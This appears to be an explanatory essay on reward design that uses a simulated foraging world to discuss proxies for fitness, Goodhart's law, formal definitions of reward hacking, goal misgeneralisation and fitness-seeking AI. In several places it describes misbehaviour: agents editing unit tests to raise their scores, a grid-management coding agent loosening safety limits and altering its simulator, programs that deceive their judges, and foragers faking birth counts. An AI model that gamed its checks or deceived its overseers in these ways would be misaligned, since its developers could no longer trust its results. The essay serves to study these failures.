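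Adding a third weight, for births, to Kanagawa and Doya's formula would be an easy and direct test, but this weight would probably matter little in their world. With their settings, one item of food raises the chance that an agent with ten units of energy gives birth at the next step from about 2.92 to 3.00 in 10,000. An agent would need about 40 million steps at each energy level to detect this difference from births alone, but the longest lives last about a million. It could learn much sooner that plenty of energy is better than none, but a reward for food immediately teaches it to eat.

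Breeding in that world is also automatic, so an agent already rewarded for food gains little from a reward for births. Selection on the third weight, the one for births, would probably be weak, and the weight could drift to a large positive or negative value by chance. To tell drift from selection, the researchers could add a fourth weight that agents inherit but that has no effect on their reward. If the weight for births became positive more consistently than the fourth weight, that would be evidence that selection favours a reward for births. The test would be more informative in a world where agents have to choose to breed.

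## How does a proxy for fitness go wrong?

Suppose the forager gets the store reward, which is one point at every step for each unit of energy it holds. Once its store is full, it can keep collecting 4 points per step. If it never dies and γ = 0.99, this is worth 4 / (1 − 0.99) = 400. Breeding empties the store, so a forager that breeds every time it is full can expect only about 137 from the moment it breeds. If it breeds once and then hoards, it can expect 313. The forager therefore gets the most reward by never breeding.

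Unlike the robots stuck in a dead end in the hard maze, the forager already earns as much reward as any behaviour could. A smaller discount factor wouldn't help, because breeding always exchanges the highest possible reward for a lower one. The designer could add a reward for each birth, but it would have to be about 87 points before breeding earned more than not breeding, so a reward of 1 would make no difference.

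Even so, the store reward can look like a good choice for much of training. Suppose, as before, that a forager with a full store breeds by accident on one step in ten until it learns not to.

| Stage of learning | Average store | Births per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Finds food every 100 steps | 1.56 | 2.4 |
| Finds food every 20 steps | 1.78 | 11.1 |
| Finds food every 10 steps | 2.00 | 20.0 |
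| The same, but breeds on only one full step in 100 | 3.29 | 7.1 |
| The same, but never breeds | 4.00 | 0 |

While the forager is learning to find food, its reward and its births rise together, so a designer who stopped watching at the third row of the table would conclude that the reward worked. Once the forager finds food as fast as it can, it can raise its average store further only by breeding less. A forager that bred as soon as it was full would have 25 births per 1,000 steps, more than any forager in the table, but its average store would be 1.50, lower than any of theirs.

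### One food reward in two worlds

A reward of 1 for each item eaten is harder to judge, because its effect depends on whether a full forager can still eat. Every item goes to one of three places, so over any stretch of time

items eaten = 4 × births + increase in the store + items wasted

If a forager can keep eating when it is full, as in the original example, it still earns reward for the wasted food and has no reason to breed.

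If a forager can't eat when it is full, it earns no more reward for as long as it stays full. A forager that breeds whenever it is full makes room to eat again, and can expect a discounted total reward of about 9.5. The same reward now makes prompt breeding the best behaviour.

In this second world, the food reward is almost a correctly shaped birth reward. With no waste, it gives 4 for each birth plus the change in the store. Potential-based shaping with the store as the potential would replace that change with 0.99 times the new store, minus the old store. The food reward therefore adds only 0.01 per stored unit per step, which is the store reward at one hundredth of its original strength. A birth needs to be worth only 0.87 to outweigh this extra reward, and here it is worth 4.

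The reward would fail again if the forager discovered that running in circles burns energy. It could then make room for more food without breeding, and it would get as much reward for the food it wasted this way as for the food it turned into offspring. A designer who tested the reward on foragers that had not yet discovered this would have no warning of the failure.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

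In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, which it calls regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy is never perfectly correlated with the goal. If a designer picks the foragers that ate the most, some will be skilled and some lucky. Suppose skill and luck contribute equally to the variation in food eaten, and both are normally distributed. If a forager ate 20 items more than average, then on average 10 of those extra items come from skill and 10 from luck. Metoyer's best searched rewards lost part of their score when retested, as this effect would produce. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers regressional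 Goodhart the easiest form to deal with, because a designer who knows how noisy the scores are can correct for the noise using Bayes' rule.

The correction matters more when errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a proxy equal to the goal plus an error. Selecting for the proxy does little harm when the error is normally distributed. But if the error and the goal both follow power laws, and very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scorers. For example, if a rare software bug credited some foragers with thousands of items they never ate, most of the top ten recorded eaters might be foragers affected by the bug.

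The hoarding forager is a case of extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range where the proxy tracks the goal. Stored energy predicts births among foragers that differ mainly in how well they find food, but not among foragers that differ in how long they put off breeding. A larger thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty had a similar effect, keeping agents near the water when they should have been eating. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Ordinary foragers don't hoard, so data from them can show how noisy the proxy is but not what happens when a forager hoards.

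In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Suppose food grows mostly in warm places. Successful foragers will then spend a lot of time in the warmth, but a forager rewarded for being warm may simply lie in the sun. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, but a model can make its answers longer without adding any.

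In adversarial Goodhart, someone or something gains by exploiting the proxy. Suppose the designer rewards a forager for each young animal it feeds, and a second species leaves its own young nearby. Selection will favour young of the second species that look like the forager's, much as cuckoos have evolved to exploit the parental behaviour of other birds. Gao and colleagues also use the term when the trained system manipulates the measure. They thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this, but warned that later models might be able to.

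### When is a proxy impossible to hack?

A designer would like to know in advance that a proxy is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected total of one reward under a behaviour π, and J₂(π) for the expected total of another. The two rewards are hackable if there are behaviours π and π′ such that

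J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable if some change in behaviour improves the proxy reward while making the true reward worse; otherwise it is unhackable.

The first example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If all three rooms matter equally and the designer rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. If the designer rewards cleaning only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, although two clean rooms are better than one. Rounding the rooms' values can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

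These safe proxies exist because the robot has only eight possible plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of behaviours, as long as they aren't all equivalent, has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and ranks the behaviours differently from the true reward. But most learning agents can also act at random, with any probabilities. Over the full set of such behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives them all the same value.

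In the world where the forager can eat when full, the food reward is hackable because one behaviour can earn more food than another but produce fewer offspring. Each behaviour can be given one score for food and one for births, from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. A forager that breeds promptly scores 1 on both, and one that does nothing scores 0 on both. A glutton that eats everything and never breeds scores 1 for food and 0 for births. A forager that tosses a coin at the start of its life to decide whether to breed promptly or do nothing averages 0.5 on both, so it eats less than the glutton but has more offspring.

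The argument works for any behaviour that scores differently on the two scales, if the coin is weighted so that its average score falls between the behaviour's two scores. The scales avoid conflict only if every behaviour scores the same on both. (If no behaviour is best on both, the best one on each scale already gives a conflict.) This version of the proof needs an agent that can commit to a coin toss, but Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion for agents that choose afresh at each step. The conclusion also holds if the designer considers only behaviours that come close to maximising the proxy.

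A designer who leaves out details and hopes they are harmless has no general guarantee that they are. Potential-based shaping passes the test because it leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. The food reward fails in both worlds, even though it makes prompt breeding the best behaviour in one of them. Even when a forager can't eat with a full store, if it discounts future rewards it still slightly prefers some early food that never leads to a birth over a single birth much later.

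Skalse and colleagues say their definition may be too strict because it counts a conflict even if no learner would ever encounter it. They stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, and cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The proofs by Skalse and colleagues cover only worlds with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend on the current step.

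### Why the true reward rises before it falls

The table of foragers shows a pattern that *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains with geometry. The paper represents each behaviour as a point whose coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible behaviours fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a behaviour's return depends on how far along that direction its point lies.

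Training on a proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. While the point is inside the solid, this also raises the true return if the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's. When the point reaches a face, it has to slide along it, which still increases the proxy but may lower the true return. For the forager, the limit of one item every ten steps is such a face. The forager can raise its store by finding more food until it reaches this limit, and after that only by breeding less.

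The risk grows with training because each new stretch along the surface tends to align less well with the proxy than the one before. The proxy therefore rises more slowly per unit of distance, which makes it easier for the true reward to fall while the proxy is still rising.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such falls occur in small artificial worlds, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They paired randomly chosen true rewards with proxies at various distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 results. This figure describes random rewards in small worlds, so a designer can't use it to estimate how often a carefully chosen proxy will fail. Falls were less likely when the proxy was closer to the true reward, and less severe when agents discounted the future more heavily.

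The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy vector

The left side equals the length of the proxy vector times the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy. If that angle plus θ exceeds 90 degrees, some true reward within the permitted range would fall. With θ = 30 degrees, for example, the designer should stop once the proxy rises less than half as fast as it would in its own direction. (Both lengths leave out any part of a reward that can't affect the ranking of behaviours.)

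In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but the agents gave up an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the kind of world. The rule has to protect against every possible true reward within the angle, so it often stops when the actual one would have kept rising. The designer also has to guess an upper limit on θ, and if the guess is too low, the agent may do as badly as it would without the rule. For a forager, estimating the angle would require at least some births to compare with the proxy, and a novice has none.

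### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy with some typical behaviour in mind. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a definition that is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. They take a base policy, meaning some existing way of behaving, and ask whether the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated over the situations and actions it produces. Reward hacking occurs if an agent that maximises the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did.

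One example is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy is the average speed of the cars. In ordinary traffic, commutes get shorter as average speed rises, but maximising average speed makes commutes longer than under the base policy.

The hoarding forager fits this definition. Under one base policy, the forager finds food every ten steps and breeds on one in ten of the steps when its store is full. Births happen only when the store is full, so if the program reads the store before the forager acts, the store reward has a correlation of about 0.20 with the birth reward. Maximising the store reward reduces births from 20 per 1,000 steps to none.

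The definition is less suited to rewards for progress, however. A forager never eats and breeds at the same step, so the food reward has a slightly negative correlation with the birth reward across steps. The food reward would therefore not count as a proxy, even in the world where it makes prompt breeding the best behaviour. A designer could avoid this by restating the goal as the change in expected births at each step, which food does increase, but would then have to estimate how much each item of food contributes.

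Laidlaw and colleagues prove that an agent can improve on the base policy's true reward if it maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from that policy. The penalty has to be larger when the proxy is less correlated with the true reward. Developers of language models already use such a penalty, usually based on how much the model's choice of actions has changed. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend basing it instead on the change in how often the agent visits each situation, measured by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence.

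For the forager, a small change in actions can produce a large change in visits. A hoarder differs from the base policy only when its store is full, and then in only one decision out of ten. But it spends its whole life with a full store, while the base policy spent a fifth of its time there. In tests on traffic, pandemic control, blood sugar regulation and a language model, penalising changes in visits gave better results on the true objective than penalising changes in actions. The method needs a base policy worth staying close to, so it is of little use to a forager that hasn't yet had any offspring.

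### Can a more capable agent be more dangerous?

A fixed proxy may do little harm while an agent is too weak to exploit it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens when the agent becomes extremely capable. They call a reward consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. Rewards for births and for food are both consequentialist.

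The model compares two agents that lack useful guidance. One knows nothing about its world or the designer's wishes and mostly achieves nothing, so things stay roughly as they are. The other understands its world perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to those wishes, and may rearrange everything in pursuit of it. The second agent is assumed to do much worse, and a result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two agents' results.

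The main theorem gives a minimum amount of information, in bits, that a proxy must contain about the true reward if a perfect maximiser is to stay above this threshold:

bits ≥ (1 / p) × D(V, v)

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the worlds it might be in. V is the threshold, and v is approximately what an agent would achieve with an unrelated reward. D measures how much a coin that lands heads with probability V differs from one that lands heads with probability v. D grows without limit as v approaches zero.

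With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues get impossible amounts because they assume that safe outcomes are vastly rarer. In their example, an outcome is the full future record of a coding agent's work, and describing one might take terabytes. Most such outcomes would be unachievable in a given world, so the designer would need to describe millions or billions of alternatives.

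The amount of information the designer needs therefore depends on how far a description of one outcome helps with others. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a description of one doesn't help with the others at all. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but it still assumes that the groups are independent of one another. If a few broad principles separated most good outcomes from most bad ones, the designer might need far less information than either theorem suggests. The theorems also assume that the reward never changes and that the agent finds the exact maximum.

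In one illustration, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping power cuts rare and for passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid this once someone had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that a complex world has too many such possibilities to list in advance. The forager's world is small enough to check, and a designer would soon notice that the forager had stopped breeding.

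They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, optimising some proxy to some limited degree does better than acting without any information, provided the uninformed options aren't all equally good. The proof doesn't show how to find the right degree, so it supports stopping early but doesn't replace a stopping rule like the one Karwowski and colleagues propose.

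### When births are the wrong thing to count

So far, births have been the goal and everything else a proxy, which was reasonable because the forager's behaviour couldn't affect its young. Now suppose it can breed with any amount of energy and pass all of it to a single offspring. Young that start with one unit of energy have a 1 per cent chance of growing up, and those that start with four have a 60 per cent chance. The forager lives for 200 steps on average.

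| Energy given to each offspring | Births in an average life | Offspring that grow up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 20 | 0.2 |
| 4 units | 5 | 3 |

A reward for births strongly favours the first strategy because it produces four times as many births as the second. Yet a lineage that follows the first strategy shrinks to a fifth of its size in each generation, while one that follows the second triples. Rewarding only offspring that grow up would fix this example, but those offspring might leave few of their own.

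In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) works out what determines the long-run success of hypothetical AI programs that design their own successors. In this model, people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, and that amount is the program's fitness. Unlike a mutated animal, a redesigned program may have little in common with its parent, so high fitness in one generation may not carry over to the next.

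Let Z(s) be the total amount of descent from one program after s generations, before any adjustment for limited resources. The lineage exponent is

g = limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows

This is the long-run growth factor per generation, which equals the geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness in each generation. Where the limit doesn't exist, Harris uses upper and lower versions.

Suppose one individual has ten offspring, but its later descendants average 0.9 each. Another has two offspring, and its later descendants average 1.1 each. The first lineage is larger for nine generations, but the second overtakes it in the tenth, and the first eventually dies out. Their exponents are 0.9 and 1.1, regardless of how many offspring the two founders had. Any count that ended before the tenth generation, such as a count of grandchildren, would therefore favor the wrong lineage.

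Biologists call a related effect "survival of the flattest". If mutations are large, the offspring of a very fit individual may fall off a narrow fitness peak, while those of a less fit one remain on a broad plateau. In Harris's formula for two inherited traits, a peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation gives a growth factor of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for a peak of height 1 that is ten times wider.

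Even fitness itself may not increase in this model, since every program could design a worse successor. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if that value is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only copies itself. Locked copies keep good designs from being lost.

Harris then asks what happens to human benefit, or utility, if it is only correlated with fitness. Under the same conditions, expected utility approaches the average utility of programs at the maximum fitness, provided this average varies smoothly with fitness and stays within limits. So if utility rises with fitness over most of the range but drops sharply near the maximum, selection will carry the population to the low value, which is another case of extremal Goodhart.

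These results also depend on the limits placed on utility. If a single program of zero fitness could cause a disaster of unlimited size, expected utility could be infinitely bad even if almost all programs had the highest fitness. The model leaves out communication between programs and any response to what people or other programs do, so the results can suggest what might go wrong but shouldn't be read as a forecast.

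In another example, people judge the programs, and a program gains fitness both by being useful and by deceiving its judges. If usefulness and deception add to fitness separately and are inherited independently, selection drives both to their maximum. Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human judges, but programs could still exploit the tests.

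### Outcome rewards for language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, much as a birth reward depends only on births, while a process reward also gives credit for individual steps of reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had rewarded R1-Zero, a forerunner of its reasoning model R1, using fixed rules that checked the final answer and its format. It avoided using a neural network as the judge because it had found that this may lead to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining the network takes extra resources. It also found it difficult to define a single step of reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct.

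Gao and colleagues had already found evidence that learned judges can fail in this way. They trained language models against a learned reward and scored the results with a separate "gold standard" reward. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary, the gold-standard score rose and then fell as optimisation continued, and the effect was weaker when the learned reward came from a larger model or more data.

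Even when a fixed rule replaces the learned judge, the agent may still be able to change what the rule checks. For example, unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, so they are a proxy for working code. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, for reports of agents that modified unit tests to improve their scores.

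## Would an agent rewarded for fitness come to pursue fitness?

Even with a perfect measure of fitness that no agent could hack, a designer would control only what happens in training. Suppose the designer rewards births, and a full store always allows a birth in the forager's world. A forager that has learned to head for food and breed when full gets as much reward as one that has learned to do whatever leads to births. The two behave identically until food stops leading to births. Then the first keeps eating, while the second looks for another way to breed.

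Finding the reward that produces the most births in training therefore doesn't settle what the trained agent will pursue afterwards. Here, an agent pursues births if it keeps acting in ways that produce them when conditions change, whether or not it has a concept of a birth.

### The argument from human evolution

Writers on AI safety often approach this question through human evolution. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that evolution optimises for genetic fitness, yet people tend to care more about food or love than about the number of their descendants. The full argument has three steps:

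1. Natural selection optimised humans for genetic fitness.
2. Humans don't pursue genetic fitness. For example, they use contraception.
3. So a designer who trains an agent for some goal shouldn't expect the agent to pursue that goal.

Critics of the first step say that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, but isn't itself what selection favours. If a breeder lets only pale moths reproduce, the genes for paleness have high fitness, but the breeder was selecting for colour. Natural selection in England favoured pale peppered moths until factory soot blackened their surroundings, then dark ones until the air cleared, and then pale ones again. On this view, selection gave humans desires for sex, children and much else, which people still have. Contraception shows only that they weigh children against other things they evolved to want.

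The usual answer is that the breeder chose a colour first and the moths' fitness followed from that choice. In the wild, a colour spreads because moths that have it survive and reproduce better, and this criterion stays the same even when the favoured colour changes. The comparison with a trained agent works under either description, because in both, selection produced particular desires that persisted when their effect on births changed.

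Contraception is fairly weak evidence for the second step, because people limited family size long before modern methods, and many who use it also want children at some point. Sperm donation is stronger evidence, because few men try it even though it can give a man dozens of genetic children with little effort or expense.

The third step is sound only in a weak form. The human case shows that an agent selected for fitness will not necessarily pursue it, but doesn't rule this out, since a few people do set out to have as many children as possible. A designer wants to know how likely each outcome is, which depends on the learning algorithm, and natural selection works very differently from reinforcement learning. Human ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at, whereas a designer can give an agent an input that signals each birth.

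### Are humans a success by evolution's own measure?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell argues that success should be measured by the number of copies of a species' genes, not by what individuals intend. By that measure, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence tended to break the link between desires and reproduction, Cannell would expect to find traces of species that built civilisations and then died out because they stopped reproducing, but no such traces are known. Many individuals do fail to reproduce, but Cannell regards this as a normal part of search by natural selection.

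One objection posted in reply is that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not its total number of copies. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but also reduces everyone's offspring as it spreads, by 20 per cent once the whole population carries it. Carriers always have more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to the whole population. Average offspring then fall to 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 of the original number, and a population that was just replacing itself shrinks by 12 per cent per generation.

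Cannell answers that selection between larger groups works against such genes. The critic replies that selection within a species is far stronger. Humans are therefore a success if measured by total copies of their genes, but most people have a far smaller share of the next generation than they could have had.

The more important difference for a designer is that selection still acts on humans and may slowly change what they desire, while a forager whose network no longer learns gets no such correction.

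### Reward as a training signal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes a similar claim about trained agents. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's choices directly, the learner changes the network's weights θ after each action by

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes this action more likely. G is the discounted reward that followed, which only scales the change, and α sets the step size. If a forager sees a red berry, walks to it and later breeds, the update strengthens whatever in the network linked the sight of red to walking. The formula does not add a representation of births or of reward.

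Turner concludes that reward shapes an agent but usually doesn't become what the agent pursues. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin probably wouldn't become one, because training would strengthen its responses to rubbish rather than an interest in the button that delivers the reward.

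Turner argues that training needn't favour agents that pursue reward, even though it selects for high reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the world, training can't distinguish an agent that pursues the goal from one that pursues red objects. The essay also cites human evolution, but only to show that selecting for something doesn't guarantee an agent that optimises it.

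A note added in 2023 limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. Reward was clearly the target for the planners that Sorg and colleagues tested, because they chose actions by predicted reward. A planner rewarded for births would change its plan at once if it learned that berries no longer led to births.

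Turner also accepts that some methods are guaranteed to find the behaviour with the highest reward if they try every action often enough, but argues that agents in the real world can't explore so thoroughly. A forager on a small grid could, but after the world changed, its estimates would be out of date until it learned new ones. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes the states an agent acts to reach from the measure of success that shapes it. Once training stops, the agent still acts but is no longer corrected by the measure, whereas humans keep learning as they act.

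### Fitness-seekers

Turner's essay doesn't analyse language models, which have usually been trained on text about rewards and training before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen existing thoughts about reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers AI systems that pursue reward or something close to it. A pattern of behaviour is fit in this sense, which doesn't involve offspring, if training selects it and it therefore influences what the AI does once people are using it.

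The essay describes three main types:

- A **reward-on-the-episode seeker** tries to get the most reward in the current run of its task.
- A **return-on-the-action seeker** tries to get the most discounted reward after its current action, which is the quantity G in the formula above.
- A **deployment influence seeker** tries to be the AI that its developers keep and use, even if it has to give up reward.

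Redwood Research finds these goals plausible because each is simple and applies to every task. A "schemer" seeks selection only as a means to some further goal. That takes extra reasoning which may never be useful in training, so training might remove it. A mix of narrower drives could also earn high reward, much as Turner expects. All these systems can behave almost equally well in training, so developers can't tell from the rewards which one they have produced.

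The essay mentions signs of something like reward-seeking in current models, but it relies mainly on argument. According to the essay, it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and real systems will probably have mixed motives. These systems may also change their goals if they reflect on them, partly because a concept such as reward has no clear meaning in many situations outside training.

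A forager rewarded for births could be fit in this sense without having any offspring. Suppose it can raise the program's count of births without breeding, but knows that the designer will delete it for doing so.

| What the forager pursues | When food stops leading to births | When it can fake births |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Keeps eating | Ignores the count |
| Births | Looks for another way to breed | Leaves the count alone |
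| Reward in the current run | Looks for another way to raise the count | Fakes births |
| Being kept by the designer | Does what the designer seems to want | Leaves the count alone |

Only the forager that pursues births pursues fitness in the biological sense.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Experiments have mostly found agents that pursue something simpler than either reward or the designer's goal. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels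 greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) found that agents also learned to pursue the coin if it could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level.

The CoinRun agents had one part that estimated values and another that chose moves. The value estimates were highest just before the end wall, but the agents kept running right in all 114 cases where Langosco and colleagues let them pass through it. A designer who relied on the value estimates to find out what the agents pursued would have been wrong.

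Another of their experiments closely resembles the choice between food and births. Agents in a maze were rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. The researchers suggest that pursuing keys was easier to learn because agents found keys more often than they opened chests. Rewarding only the final event therefore didn't prevent the agents from pursuing an earlier step.

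In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how often training worlds must separate the proxy from the goal for an agent to learn the goal. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the agent is within 0.05 of the best average reward. If only 3 per cent of training worlds separate the two, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.03 on average, so training may never correct it. In two of their tasks, standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the worlds separated the proxy from the goal. In a third task, the threshold was about 1 per cent.

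They also tested methods that train the agent more often on worlds where it has high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best possible score. A mouse that always runs to one corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else. In most cases, these methods kept the agent from learning the wrong goal even when such worlds were too rare for standard training to do so. However, one version did worse than standard training in the task with keys and chests. It estimated the best possible score from the agent's past results, and agents seldom scored well by chance in worlds with few chests. Rare births could cause the same problem.

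A wrong goal can also survive later training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, training most of them first on one object and then on another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. Its choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs.

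In these mazes, agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, agents also learned to value the new feature less. A forager trained first on food and then on births might therefore still value food somewhat, although the mazes are much simpler than a world in which agents reproduce.

### A test with two groups of foragers

The experiment with keys and chests had no group rewarded for keys, so it can't show whether rewarding the earlier step makes the problem worse. A test with foragers could compare the two rewards. Suppose foragers can eat berries or seeds, both of which fill the store, and they choose when to breed. Berries are more common, and a full forager can't eat, so breeding promptly is best under either reward. The designer rewards one group for births and the other for each item eaten, and trains both groups until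 they have the same number of offspring.

The designer then changes the berries so that they still keep a forager alive but no longer fill its store. Seeds work as before, and each forager can see how full its store is. The main measure is how often foragers choose seeds over berries. This varies less by luck than the number of births does.

If the foragers no longer learn and have never encountered the changed berries, both groups may well keep eating them, as the other agents kept collecting keys. If the group rewarded for births switched to seeds, that would rule out a simple taste for berries. But it wouldn't prove that these foragers pursued births, since they might be pursuing a full store instead. To check, the designer could make breeding depend on something other than the store, such as reaching a nest that the foragers already know how to use.

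The two rewards should differ more in their effects if a few training worlds already contain the changed berries. A birth reward gives foragers a reason to avoid these berries, but a food reward is the same for both kinds of berry, so foragers would not learn the difference however varied their training. The same applies if foragers keep learning after the change, although a forager rewarded only for births might eat many useless berries before its estimates adjusted.

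A third group could receive the birth reward with potential-based shaping, using stored energy as the potential. Only a normal berry would then earn an immediate reward, so the first changed berry these foragers ate would give them evidence of the change, before they could detect a lack of births.
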